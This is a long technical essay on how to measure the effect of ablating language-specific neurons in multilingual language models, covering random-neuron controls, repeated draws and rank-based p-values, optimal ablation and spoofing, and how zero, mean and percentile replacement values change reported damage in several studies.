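Almost all of Mistral's collateral damage to English disappears when measured against the same-layer control. Removing French neurons from these layers lowered its English score by 5.2 points and removing Spanish neurons lowered it by 5.6, while removing random neurons lowered it by 6.8. The on-target damage shrinks by a third but remains substantial, except in French, which scored 24.8 without its own neurons and 25.2 without the random ones. In Vicuna, removing other languages' neurons severely damages English reasoning relative to either control.

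Zhao and colleagues noticed that deactivating random neurons did more damage in the task-solving layers. They took this as evidence that those layers do the reasoning, and wrote in their slides, *How do LLMs handle multilingualism?*, that random deactivation there "matters most". If so, researchers also need to subtract the damage from random deactivation before attributing a reasoning loss to language neurons in those layers.

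Only four of their nine language-specific conditions have a random control drawn from the same layers and modules. One of the largest collateral losses occurred in a condition without one, where removing language-specific attention neurons from Vicuna's task-solving layers cut the English knowledge score from 57.8 to 33.7. The random controls for that test came from the feed-forward part, the whole of the task-solving layers or the whole model. Removing random neurons from the whole of those layers lowered the score by only 1.8 points, so the choice of layers alone probably doesn't explain a loss of 24 points. The type of neuron might, because an attention-only set removes more attention neurons than a mixed set of the same size.

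### What to match

A random control should resemble the selected set in every property that affects damage, except its connection to the language.

Number and layer are the easiest properties to match. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) removed the same number of random attention heads (the parallel units within an attention block) from each layer as had been selected there, because layers contribute different amounts to the model's final output. Zhao and colleagues seem to have matched only the total within a group of 22 layers, so the selected neurons could be clustered in two or three of those layers.

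Random controls should also match the targeted neurons by module, down to the individual matrix. In Mistral, each group of four query heads shares one set of keys and values, whereas in Vicuna every head has its own. Deactivating a key column in Mistral therefore alters four heads at once, so a control with too few key columns would be too mild. This sharing may partly explain why deactivating random attention neurons damaged English reasoning more in Mistral than in Vicuna, though Zhao and colleagues did not test it.

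The remaining properties are how often a neuron is active and how much it adds when active. Zhao and colleagues' method selects neurons whose removal changes a layer's output a lot on every document. Typical random neurons from the same layer add much less, as in Tang and colleagues' experiment. Vicuna's 11.2-point excess loss in English reasoning could therefore come from removing neurons that are constantly active, add a lot and are used in every language. One result in the knowledge test seems to fit this explanation, since removing the Spanish attention neurons from Vicuna's task-solving layers left English at 20.4%, about chance for five options and lower than Spanish at 25.0%.

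A better control would replace each selected neuron with an unselected one from the same layer and matrix that has a similar activation frequency and average output size on text in the target language. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* instead matches how far the ablation moves each neuron from its normal value. For Spanish, exact matches may be scarce because any neuron with a large effect on every Spanish document is already on the Spanish list. The researcher could then use neurons from another language's list, excluding any that are also on the Spanish list. Strict matching also leaves fewer candidates, so repeated draws share many neurons and vary less than independent draws would.

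### Why one random draw is not enough

Zhao and colleagues' tables give the same English score after a random ablation whichever language it is paired with, which suggests that they drew only one random set per condition. The large difference in Mistral could therefore be partly due to chance. The task-solving layers are 23 of its 32 layers, so an all-layer set spread evenly would have about 72% of its neurons there. If damage were proportional to the number of neurons ablated in those layers, the all-layer set should have lowered the English score by about 4.9 points, but it lowered it by 0.8. Damage need not be proportional, and the two sets may have contained different shares of attention neurons. Still, it is quite possible that the task-solving set happened to include a few neurons that Mistral relies on heavily.

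Xu recommends at least five draws when a random control has a large or surprising effect, and considers one adequate when the effect is small and one-sided. By that standard, Mistral needed more draws, because it lost 6.8 points under the random control and only 7.8 when the language-specific neurons were removed from the same layers.

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, removed from a code model the neurons associated with elements of Python and compared the damage with that from removing 200 random sets of equal size. A few of the random sets had far larger effects than the rest, and a mean and standard deviation describe such long-tailed results poorly.

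Here is an invented example. A researcher removes a model's Japanese neurons, and English reasoning falls by 6.0 points. Ten matched random sets, sorted by damage, give these losses on the same questions:

| Random set | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English loss | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 6.8 |

The average random loss is 2.0, so the excess damage is 4.0 points. With only set 1 as the control, the excess would have been 5.6, while with only set 10, the Japanese neurons would have seemed to matter less to English than random ones. The standard deviation of the random losses is 1.85, which puts the observed loss 2.2 standard deviations above their average. If random losses followed a bell curve, a loss at least that large would occur about 1.5% of the time, but one of the ten random sets caused a larger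 one.

Ranking the results avoids assuming a bell curve. If the Japanese neurons were just another random set, each of the eleven sets would be equally likely to take any rank. The Japanese set ranks second, and the chance of ranking first or second is 2/11, or 18%. In general, if $b$ of $m$ random sets do at least as much damage as the selected one, this probability is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

The ten draws leave it uncertain whether the Japanese neurons are especially important to English. Suppose that Japanese fell by 9.2 points and that none of the ten random sets lowered it by more than 3. Then $p$ is 1/11, or 9%, the lowest value that ten draws can give. It takes 19 draws to reach 5% and 99 to reach 1%. However large the difference, the lowest possible $p$ is 50% with a single draw, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, and 1/201 with 200 draws, as in Wilam's experiment.

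Using more test questions does not remove the need to draw more random sets of neurons. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) compares selected neurons with matched random ones across 100 text examples. This tests whether the difference depends on the choice of examples, but not whether another random set would give the same result. A full damage matrix needs still more draws because it has many entries. With six languages, 30 of them are off-target, so one or two would be expected to look significant by chance at a 5% threshold.

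## How the replacement value can itself cause damage

Ablation replaces a neuron's value with another, and the new value can itself cause damage. A random control removes only part of this effect, because a replacement value that suits ordinary neurons may suit language neurons badly. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) offer a way to separate the effect of losing the original value from the damage caused by its replacement.

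### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson use "deletion" for the loss of the original activation, whose information about the input later layers can no longer use, and "spoofing" for the harm done by the value that replaces it. The inserted value can make the model treat one input as if it were another. It can also conflict with the network's other activations, which puts later layers into a state that never occurred in training and that they have not learned to handle.

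A classifier that sees only two inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart illustrates how a replacement value can cause damage beyond deleting information. The loss is the KL divergence, which is zero when the ablated model predicts the same probabilities as the intact one and grows as the two diverge. If the component stopped conveying anything, a well-behaved classifier would give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. If an experimenter instead fixes the component at its value for the second input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label whenever the first input appears, and the loss is infinite. The component no longer distinguishes the inputs in either case, so deletion alone can't explain the difference in loss.

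A replacement value that a neuron really takes can still conflict with the values of other neurons. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric reason. Suppose the natural values of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both occur. Copying the first neuron's value from (1, 0) into (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and never occurs naturally. They prove that this can happen with almost any shape of natural values. It may do no harm if later layers ignore the difference.

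Li and Janson go further, arguing that almost any change to a single neuron creates an unnatural combination, because the other neurons in its layer usually determine its value almost exactly. The damage depends on how later layers respond, and distance is a poor guide to that. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted dormant pathways in four language models and found that common measures of how unnatural an activation was could not reliably identify which interventions worked through those pathways.

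### The least harmful constant

To isolate deletion, Li and Janson ask how well the model could have done without the component if everything else stayed the same. Let $M(x)$ be the intact model's prediction on input $x$, and $M(x, r)$ its prediction when the component has the value $r$ instead of its own. The expected loss from giving every input the same constant is

$$g(r) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M(x, r),\, M(x))\big]$$

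Optimal ablation uses the constant $a^*$ that makes $g$ as small as possible. The loss that remains, $g(a^*)$, is the optimal loss gap.

No other replacement that ignores the input can do better. Such a replacement, $R$, may be a fixed number, as in zero and mean ablation. It may also be random, as in resampling ablation, which copies the component's value from another input drawn at random. Because $R$ is independent of $x$, the expected loss when $R$ happens to equal $r$ is simply $g(r)$. Averaging over the possible values of $R$ gives

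$$\mathbb{E}_{x,R}\big[\mathcal{L}(M(x, R),\, M(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_R[g(R)] \ge g(a^*)$$

since $g$ is never below $g(a^*)$. All these methods delete everything that the component conveyed about the input, so Li and Janson attribute any loss above the optimal gap to spoofing.

The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, which copies the component's value from an altered version of the same input. That value still carries information about the original input, such as its sentence structure.

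There is no general formula for $a^*$. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. In one special case the mean is already the best constant: the loss is squared error, and the output depends linearly on the component, at a rate unrelated to the component's value. For a neuron with activation $a$, mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, the loss from a constant $r$ is then proportional to

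$$\mathbb{E}[(a - r)^2] = s^2 + (\mu - r)^2$$

In a linear network, replacing a neuron's activation with any constant causes a deletion loss equal to the activation's variance, $s^2$. The constant also causes a spoofing loss equal to its squared distance from the mean activation. Resampling the activation gives a total loss of $2s^2$, twice the loss from using the mean, because the original and the replacement both vary. Real networks are not linear, so their best constant can be far from the mean.

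### The test on GPT-2 small

Li and Janson tested the method on GPT-2 small using the indirect object identification task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the model should continue with "John". They ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks separately. For the counterfactual, they replaced the names in each prompt with other names.

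| Replacement | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled value | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual value | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about 89% of the damage from zero ablation was avoidable, compared with 67% for mean ablation and 82% for resampling. Zero ablation's ranking of the components was also the least similar to counterfactual ablation's, so it changed both which components seemed important and how important they seemed.

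Some of the avoidable damage is probably not spoofing. Li and Janson acknowledge that a trained constant may help the model do the task in a way it normally doesn't. A constant can also preserve information that all the inputs share. Every prompt in this task calls for a name, so if a head helps the model produce names in general, a well-chosen constant could do the same, and the head's measured importance would fall.

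Optimal constants kept their advantage when they ablated most of the model at once. For each method, they searched for the 1,000 connections, out of 32,491, that best preserved the task when they ablated the rest. The remaining loss was 62% lower with optimal constants than with means, and 88% lower than with resampled values. This test is closer to a language ablation, which changes hundreds or thousands of neurons together, so the best constant for each neuron depends on the values that replace the others.

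In a less favourable independent test, *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, found that optimal constants worked about as well as means for finding the parts of a model that matter to a task. It trained the constants separately instead of jointly with the search, and it judged the results by counterfactual ablation, so it didn't test Li and Janson's full procedure. It also reports that optimal ablation takes too long to run on larger models, which limits its use on the models in which researchers study language neurons.

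The percentages come from ablating whole heads and blocks in a small model on one English task, so they don't show what share of the damage from ablating multilingual neurons is due to spoofing.

### One constant for several languages

The proof applies to multilingual neurons, but only to the average loss over a chosen set of inputs, so the constant that does the least harm on French text may not do the least harm on Chinese text. The argument that follows is based on this fact, not on experimental results.

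Suppose a neuron's activation averages 2.0 on Japanese, 0.1 on French and 1.5 on Chinese, and an experimenter ablates it to impair Japanese. With equal amounts of text in each language, the pooled mean is 1.2 and the non-Japanese mean is 0.8. The table shows how far each replacement moves the neuron from its average in each language.

| Replacement | Value | Japanese | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
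| Zero | 0 | −2.0 | −0.1 | −1.5 |
| Pooled mean | 1.2 | −0.8 | +1.1 | −0.3 |
| Non-Japanese mean | 0.8 | −1.2 | +0.7 | −0.7 |

Setting the neuron to zero hardly affects French, but it removes most of the neuron's usual contribution on Chinese. The pooled mean is close to the Chinese average but twelve times the usual value for French. If a high value signals Chinese or Japanese characters to later layers, the model may process French text as if it contained them. The non-Japanese mean falls between the French and Chinese averages and is normal for neither language.

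In the linear case, the spoofing loss is the square of each entry. If all three languages are equally sensitive to the neuron, the ratio of the Japanese loss to the average of the French and Chinese losses is 4.00/1.13, or 3.5, when the neuron is set to zero; 1.44/0.49, or 2.9, when it is set to the non-Japanese mean; and 0.64/0.65, or 1.0, when it is set to the pooled mean. Leaving deletion aside, the neuron looks fairly specific to Japanese or not specific at all, depending on the replacement value.

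Subtracting the damage from a random-neuron control would not solve this. Researchers select language neurons because their activations differ between languages, so a single constant fits these neurons worst. Most random neurons differ much less. In Llama-3.1-8B, the median neuron's average activations in seven languages have a spread of only 0.077, according to *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*. A mean over several languages is therefore a fairly normal value for a typical random neuron in any of them. The control causes little spoofing, so subtracting its damage leaves in most of the spoofing damage from the language neurons.

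Training an optimal constant for each language would create a different problem. Suppose a neuron is always exactly 2.0 on Japanese text and only signals that the text is Japanese. The best constant for Japanese text alone is then 2.0, so the replacement changes nothing, the measured damage is zero, and the neuron seems irrelevant. The constant has kept what all the inputs share, which here is the signal the experimenter wanted to remove. Kojima and colleagues relied on such a signal when they fixed neurons at their median for a language to make a model write in that language. Measuring on-target damage therefore requires a replacement that doesn't come from the target language alone.

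A constant trained on one language is more useful for measuring collateral damage. With the same neurons ablated, the experimenter could find the value that does the least harm to French, then compare the French loss under that value with the French loss under the value used in the attack. No constant can give a lower French loss than the first value. The difference between the two losses comes from the choice of value, so reporting it as damage from removing "Japanese neurons" would be misleading.

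Averages also hide variation within a language. The Chinese average of 1.5 could come from a neuron whose activation is 3 on half the tokens and 0 on the other half. Fixing the activation at 1.5 would match the average but give later layers a value they never normally receive.

### The case for zero and the case against it

Zero is the simplest replacement value. It needs no reference text, so two laboratories that zero the same neurons in the same model perform the same experiment. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, point out that the parts of a transformer add their outputs to the residual stream, so setting a part's output to zero is equivalent to removing the part. Setting the output to its mean is equivalent to replacing the part with a fixed bias. An engineer who plans to delete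 neurons should test zero, because any spoofing it causes will also occur in the pruned model.

The argument for using zero as the replacement value is stronger in a gated network, because only a gate of zero turns the neuron off. If the gate is fixed at its mean, the neuron's second signal still carries information about the input. The proof that an optimal constant is the best replacement applies only to the gate.

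Zero also fits LAPE, which selects neurons based on how often their activations are positive. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* calls zero a natural counterfactual for such methods, but uses the non-target mean in its own experiments.

The main objection to replacing a neuron's activation with zero is that zero is an arbitrary value, with no reason to expect it to be neutral, as Li and Subramani (2026) argue in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. Li and Janson describe how training with dropout can make it neutral. Dropout sets random units to zero during training, so later layers learn to treat zero as missing information. This would also encourage the network to spread each function over many units, which makes individual units harder to interpret. Without such training, zero can be far outside a neuron's usual range. This is a particular risk for the neurons LAPE selects,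 because its activity threshold favours neurons that are often active in their language. Zero can also have too little effect, since it barely changes the value of a neuron that marks a language by staying slightly negative, as many English neurons do.

In some experiments, the choice of replacement value hardly changes the conclusion. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared neurons that matter to different kinds of task in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using zero, mean and counterfactual values. Ablating a domain's own neurons lowered accuracy in that domain more than ablating other domains' neurons did, and this held for every domain and all three values.

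Li and Subramani repeated their ablations, setting neurons to their mean activations instead of zero, in five models of up to 4 billion parameters and on six English tasks. They selected neurons by two methods. In their main setting, the accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.86 for the first method and 0.80 for the second, so largely the same ablations did the most harm. The replacement value had more effect on how task-specific the damage appeared, which they measured as the loss from ablating a task's own neurons minus the average loss from ablating other tasks' neurons. With the first method, this difference averaged 29.4 percentage points under zero ablation and 36.1 under mean ablation. In Llama-3.2-3B, it rose from 19.9 points to 32.2, so using only zero ablation would have made the selected neurons in that model look much less task-specific.

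## Four replacement values tested on Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo

The replacement value can determine whether an ablation seems harmless or catastrophic on multilingual tasks. In *Language-Specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) overwrote the same language neurons with several values. They argued that zero is not a true "off" state, because setting neurons to zero raised perplexity without lowering task scores much. Their tables support this on one of their two tasks, but on the other, zeroing the neurons that LAPE selected lowered scores by 9 to 33 points.

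### Models, tasks and replacement values

Mondal and colleagues studied whether language neurons could help a model apply a skill learned in English to languages it handles less well. They fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B, on English examples of a task, then tested each in another language while overwriting that language's neurons.

One task was XNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The XNLI languages were Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu. The other task was XQuAD, in which the model answers a question with a phrase from a passage, and the languages were Vietnamese, Hindi and Chinese. Fine-tuning matters here because ablation can't reveal damage to an ability the model doesn't have. When Gurgurov and colleagues tested Mistral Nemo on XNLI without fine-tuning, it scored 33% to 35% in every language, about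 chance for three options. The fine-tuned models scored between 66.8% and 80.5% before ablation.

Mondal and colleagues selected neurons with LAPE and with a percentile rule, "Act Prob 90p". They applied LAPE to the seven languages that Tang and colleagues used and, separately, to English and nine languages of India. The percentile rule uses activation probabilities from one language at a time and selects the same number of neurons for each. Since it doesn't compare languages, it could select neurons that are active in all of them. The two methods selected largely different neurons.

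The four main replacement values were the neuron's mean activation, its 90th percentile, zero and its 10th percentile. The mean and percentiles were calculated from Wikipedia text in the language under test, so a Hindi neuron set to its mean was held at its average activation on Hindi text.

### Scores under each value

Replacing activations with zero lowered XNLI accuracy by at most 1.6 points, and by 0.9 on average, across the twelve combinations of model, selection method and language. Other replacement values sometimes lowered it far more. For example, setting the Vietnamese neurons selected by the percentile rule to the mean reduced Mistral's accuracy from 80.5% to 67.4%, and setting them to the 10th percentile reduced it to 40.7%.

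The XQuAD results vary much more. Each cell shows exact match (the percentage of answers identical to the reference), followed by F1, which also counts partial overlap.

| Model and selection | Language | Intact | Zero | 10th percentile | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LAPE | Vietnamese | 41 (73.5) | 32 (69.2) | 10 (43.2) | 40 (72.9) | 31 (69.5) |
| Llama, LAPE | Hindi | 38 (64.1) | 23 (49.9) | 37 (62.8) | 40 (65.5) | 36 (65.4) |
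| Llama, LAPE | Chinese | 56 (77.5) | 33 (63.2) | 33 (63.2) | 10 (62.8) | 3 (56.1) |
| Mistral, LAPE | Vietnamese | 39 (74.6) | 13 (45.0) | 11 (41.2) | 42 (76.8) | 40 (75.0) |
| Mistral, LAPE | Hindi | 38 (66.9) | 22 (51.7) | 36 (66.1) | 35 (65.9) | 37 (66.6) |
| Mistral, LAPE | Chinese | 47 (74.9) | 14 (53.3) | 24 (68.9) | 24 (74.0) | 0 (61.6) |
| Llama, percentile rule | Vietnamese | 41 (73.6) | 42 (73.8) | 36 (70.3) | 39 (73.0) | 23 (64.9) |
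| Llama, percentile rule | Hindi | 38 (64.1) | 38 (62.9) | 31 (58.6) | 34 (60.7) | 36 (62.8) |
| Llama, percentile rule | Chinese | 56 (77.5) | 55 (78.5) | 50 (73.6) | 61 (80.7) | 56 (78.8) |
| Mistral, percentile rule | Vietnamese | 39 (74.6) | 39 (74.5) | 0 (6.5) | 11 (43.3) | 29 (63.9) |
| Mistral, percentile rule | Hindi | 38 (66.9) | 33 (63.8) | 0 (11.9) | 26 (54.4) | 37 (68.9) |
| Mistral, percentile rule | Chinese | 47 (74.9) | 48 (76.2) | 0 (17.0) | 46 (77.4) | 20 (59.8) |

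Mondal and colleagues wrote that low percentiles clearly reduce performance and that zero causes no similar drop, which holds for the percentile rule's neurons but not for LAPE's. With the percentile rule's neurons, exact match fell by an average of 0.7 points under zero and 24 under the 10th percentile. With LAPE's neurons, it fell by an average of 20 points under zero and 18 under the 10th percentile, and zero did at least as much damage as the 10th percentile in four of the six cases. Whether zero looks harmless therefore depends on the task, the selection method and the value it is compared with.

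Llama's large loss in Chinese is less certain than the other large losses. Its Chinese scores are identical on both measures whether the replacement value is zero or the 10th percentile, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

### Whether zero switches a neuron off

Mechanically, zero is exactly "off", because a neuron whose gate is zero adds nothing. A lower value makes the neuron do something else.

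In the paper's activation statistics, the average 10th percentile is about −0.67 in Llama and −1.02 in Mistral. A gate activation can't fall below −0.28, so these numbers probably describe the gate's input, before the Swish function. An input of −0.67 gives a gate activation of −0.23. If the neuron's second signal is 2, the neuron subtracts 0.46 times its output vector. If Mondal and colleagues instead inserted −0.67 after Swish, they gave the gate a value it never has naturally.

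Setting neurons to the 10th percentile can't remove more information than setting them to zero, which silences them completely. Zeroing the Chinese neurons that the percentile rule selected in Mistral left exact match at 48, one point above the intact model. The drop in exact match to 0 under the 10th percentile must therefore come from the inserted values, an effect Li and Janson call spoofing. It doesn't show that zeroing failed to switch the neurons off.

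LAPE's neurons show a different pattern, which is clearest in the fuller set of percentiles that Mondal and colleagues give in an appendix. These are exact-match scores on XQuAD:

| Model and language | Intact | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Vietnamese | 41 | 4 | 10 | 39 | 40 | 32 |
| Mistral, Vietnamese | 39 | 10 | 11 | 37 | 42 | 13 |
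| Llama, Hindi | 38 | 38 | 37 | 39 | 40 | 23 |
| Mistral, Hindi | 38 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 35 | 22 |

In both models, the damage from setting the Vietnamese neurons to zero fell between the damage from setting them to their 10th and 25th percentile values. For Hindi, zero did far more damage than even the 5th percentile value. This would make sense if the Vietnamese neurons often go negative on Vietnamese text, so that zero is a fairly ordinary value for them, while the Hindi neurons almost never go negative on Hindi text, so that zero is extreme.

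Replacing the gate values with their mean did almost no damage in these four cases, although it removes all variation between tokens. Performance on this task seems to depend on these neurons staying near their usual level for the language, and on little else about them. If so, replacing the values with zero did damage because it removed a steady signal of the text's language, which is the kind of effect that ablating language neurons is supposed to measure.

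A better argument that zero isn't neutral is that negative gate inputs carry information. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) raised only the negative gate inputs to zero in a small share of each layer's neurons, choosing those whose inputs were distributed least like a bell curve. Changing 2% of the neurons this way doubled the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B. In such neurons, setting negative gate inputs to zero erases distinctions that the model uses, even though these neurons would count as "inactive" under LAPE.

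Gurgurov and colleagues also found zero too weak when they deactivated the neurons of English and other widely used languages to see which language Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo would fall back on. They instead set the neurons to −1 in Llama and −2.5 in Mistral while asking the models 70 English questions. They describe changing the activations after the gate's nonlinear function, where both values are far below anything the gate can produce. A language switch under those settings shows that reversing the neurons can push a model out of English, but not that the model needs them to write English.

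### Exact match and F1

Setting Llama's Chinese neurons to their mean cut exact match from 56 to 10, but F1 fell only from 77.5 to 62.8. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of the answer that appears in the reference, with recall $R$, the share of the reference that appears in the answer:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An answer that contains the whole reference and an equal amount of extra text has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Its F1 is 0.67, and it fails exact match.

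A change of format or length explains most of the loss in exact matches better than a switch to another language does. An English answer would usually share almost no characters with a Chinese reference. If the 46 points of lost exact matches had all become English answers, and the other answers had kept their scores, F1 would have dropped to 31.5. Assuming again that the other answers kept their scores, the answers that stopped matching exactly still scored 0.68 on average. That is about what they would score if the model gave the right phrase plus an equal amount of extra text.

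In Mistral, the same replacement halved exact match in Chinese, from 47 to 24, but lowered F1 by only 0.9. The answers that stopped matching must have been almost right. A Chinese full stop at the end of each would be enough to prevent an exact match if the scoring program removed only English punctuation.

Kojima and colleagues saw something similar in translation. They asked LLaMA-2 7B to translate into German and fixed its German neurons at their German median, not at zero as Mondal and colleagues wrongly cite them as doing. The share of output in German rose from 96% to 99%, but translation quality fell, with the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, dropping from 32.8 to 24.4. Xie, Kim and colleagues, in *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, also found that such interventions have little effect on the output language once the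 prompt specifies it. In instruction-tuned models, the interventions reduced unwanted-language output by an average of only 0.83%.

Replacing activations with zero produced a different pattern of losses. For Hindi with LAPE's neurons, exact match fell by 15 points in Llama and 16 in Mistral, and F1 fell by 14.2 and 15.2. The two measures fall by similar amounts when correct answers are replaced by answers that share almost nothing with the reference. Either English answers or wrong answers in Hindi could have this effect, and the scores don't show which occurred. Running a language classifier on the answers, as Gurgurov and colleagues did in their experiments, would show which language they were in.

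### Higher perplexity without lower scores

Mondal and colleagues measured perplexity for each pair of ablated and tested languages. They found that replacing activations with zero raised perplexity substantially, and concluded that this increase did not translate directly into worse task performance, which holds for XNLI.

A likely reason performance fell more on XQuAD is that it requires an answer in the language, while XNLI only requires a choice between three labels. In Llama 3.1, Gurgurov and colleagues found that the neurons LAPE identified were concentrated in layers 17 to 28 of 32, and that words in the target language emerged mostly in layers 25 to 30. Removing neurons in these layers could damage the model's ability to write Hindi while leaving most of its understanding intact. Mondal and colleagues did not test this explanation, and XQuAD differs from XNLI in other ways, such as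 passage length.

Kong and colleagues showed in a more controlled comparison that perplexity doesn't determine task scores. In Llama 3.1 8B, they applied the same intervention to either 1% of the neurons in each layer or the 40% whose inputs were distributed most like a bell curve, a share chosen to raise perplexity by a similar amount. Intervening on the small set sharply reduced the model's ability to tell grammatical English sentences from ungrammatical ones, but the large set had little effect on it. On eight tests of reasoning, knowledge and reading, errors rose by about 11 percentage points with the large set and only 4 with the small one.

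### Missing measurements of collateral damage

Mondal and colleagues report task scores only for the language whose neurons they overwrote. The 33-point loss in Mistral's Chinese, for example, is damage to the targeted language. They did not test whether zeroing the Chinese neurons also made the model worse at answering questions in Vietnamese or Hindi, so their only evidence on collateral damage is the perplexity matrix. Large perplexity increases came with tiny losses on XNLI and large ones on XQuAD, so a small increase in another language's perplexity is weak evidence that its task performance was unharmed.

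Other researchers have tested how strengthening language neurons affects tasks across languages, with conflicting results. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* covers 18 languages and three models, and reports that amplifying one language's neurons generally worsened results in the others. Gurgurov and colleagues added the neurons' average activations to their existing values and found mostly neutral effects or modest gains, especially between related languages. Neither result shows what removing the neurons would do.

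The inference experiments also lack a control that overwrites random neurons. Mondal and colleagues used random neurons only in a fine-tuning comparison, where training ten per layer gave almost the same XNLI scores in Llama as training language neurons. Mistral's fall to zero exact matches in all three languages could therefore result from fixing that many neurons at their 10th percentiles, whatever language the neurons are associated with.

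## Benchmark scores when random neurons do more damage than selected ones

In *CRANE*, a study of LLaMA-2 7B, Le and Li (2026) included the random control that Mondal and colleagues lacked. They zeroed neurons that either LAPE or their own method, CRANE, had selected for English, Chinese or Vietnamese, and zeroed random neurons for comparison. They tested all three languages after each ablation. In every language, the random neurons did more damage than the neurons LAPE had selected for that language. In Chinese, they also did more damage than the neurons CRANE had selected for Chinese.

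### How CRANE selects neurons

LAPE counts how often a neuron is active. Le and Li object that a neuron can be active on Chinese text without being necessary for the model's Chinese, so CRANE starts from each neuron's contribution to the output. It calculates this with layer-wise relevance propagation, which takes the score behind a prediction and passes it back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the units that produced it. In the simplest version, if three neurons contribute 4, 3 and −1 to a score of 6, those numbers are their relevances. CRANE combines each neuron's relevances over the tokens of a text into one value $R$.

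It then calculates the kurtosis of those values in each language, where $\mu$ is their mean and $\sigma$ their standard deviation:

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(R-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}$$

A neuron goes on the Chinese list if its kurtosis, relative to other neurons in its layer, is high on Chinese texts and low on English and Vietnamese ones.

Kurtosis is an odd choice for finding neurons that are important for a language, because it depends on the shape of the relevance distribution and not on how large the values are. A neuron with a relevance of 10 on one Chinese text in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 98. A neuron with a relevance of 10 on half the texts and 0 on the rest contributes fifty times as much in total, but its kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible value. The rule therefore favours neurons that are highly relevant to a few texts. Le and Li acknowledge that other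 statistics might work too, and they treat the selected neurons only as candidates until an ablation confirms their importance.

### Scores after each ablation

All three benchmarks are multiple-choice tests with four options per question. MMLU tests general knowledge in English, and C-Eval has exam questions in Chinese from 52 subjects. The third is the Vietnamese version of the reading test from *The Belebele Benchmark* (Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues, 2023).

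For each language, Le and Li used the same number of neurons for each of the three methods and drew the random ones from the same kinds of module. They do not report these numbers or any matching by layer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the loss relative to the intact model in brackets, where a negative loss is a gain.

| Neurons set to zero | MMLU (English) | C-Eval (Chinese) | Belebele (Vietnamese) | LangSpec-F1 |
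|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.79 | 34.70 | 37.22 | – |
| LAPE, English | 45.76 (0.03) | 33.51 (1.19) | 37.11 (0.11) | 0.001 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 45.89 (−0.10) | 34.10 (0.60) | 37.78 (−0.56) | 0.034 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.53 (0.26) | 33.80 (0.90) | 38.33 (−1.11) | 0.000 |
| CRANE, English | 34.83 (10.96) | 28.01 (6.69) | 28.11 (9.11) | 0.333 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.66 (2.13) | 33.14 (1.56) | 33.44 (3.78) | 0.078 |
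| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.17 (10.62) | 28.16 (6.54) | 22.33 (14.89) | 0.475 |
| Random, "English" | 42.49 (3.30) | 31.80 (2.90) | 36.78 (0.44) | 0.127 |
| Random, "Chinese" | 43.75 (2.04) | 31.65 (3.05) | 36.00 (1.22) | 0.153 |
| Random, "Vietnamese" | 44.86 (0.93) | 32.69 (2.01) | 36.00 (1.22) | 0.060 |

The last column is Le and Li's measure of how specific the damage is to the target language. The label on each random set only shows which language's budget that set matches.

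### Why random neurons might do more damage

Ablating the English neurons selected by LAPE lowered the model's MMLU score by 0.03 points, while ablating a random set of the same size lowered it by 3.30 points. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so the difference is roughly 460 correct answers, far too many to attribute to the choice of test questions.

One possible reason is that LAPE finds few English neurons in this model. Tang and colleagues list only 95, against 583 for Chinese and 836 for Vietnamese. To ablate more than that, Le and Li would have had to relax LAPE's limits on entropy or activity. Relaxing the activity limit admits neurons that are rarely active, and zeroing those does almost nothing. If they ablated only 95 neurons, the damage from random ablation would be hard to explain, because when Zhao and colleagues removed roughly 1,000 random neurons from a chatbot built on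 the same model, its score on an English knowledge test fell by 0.1 points.

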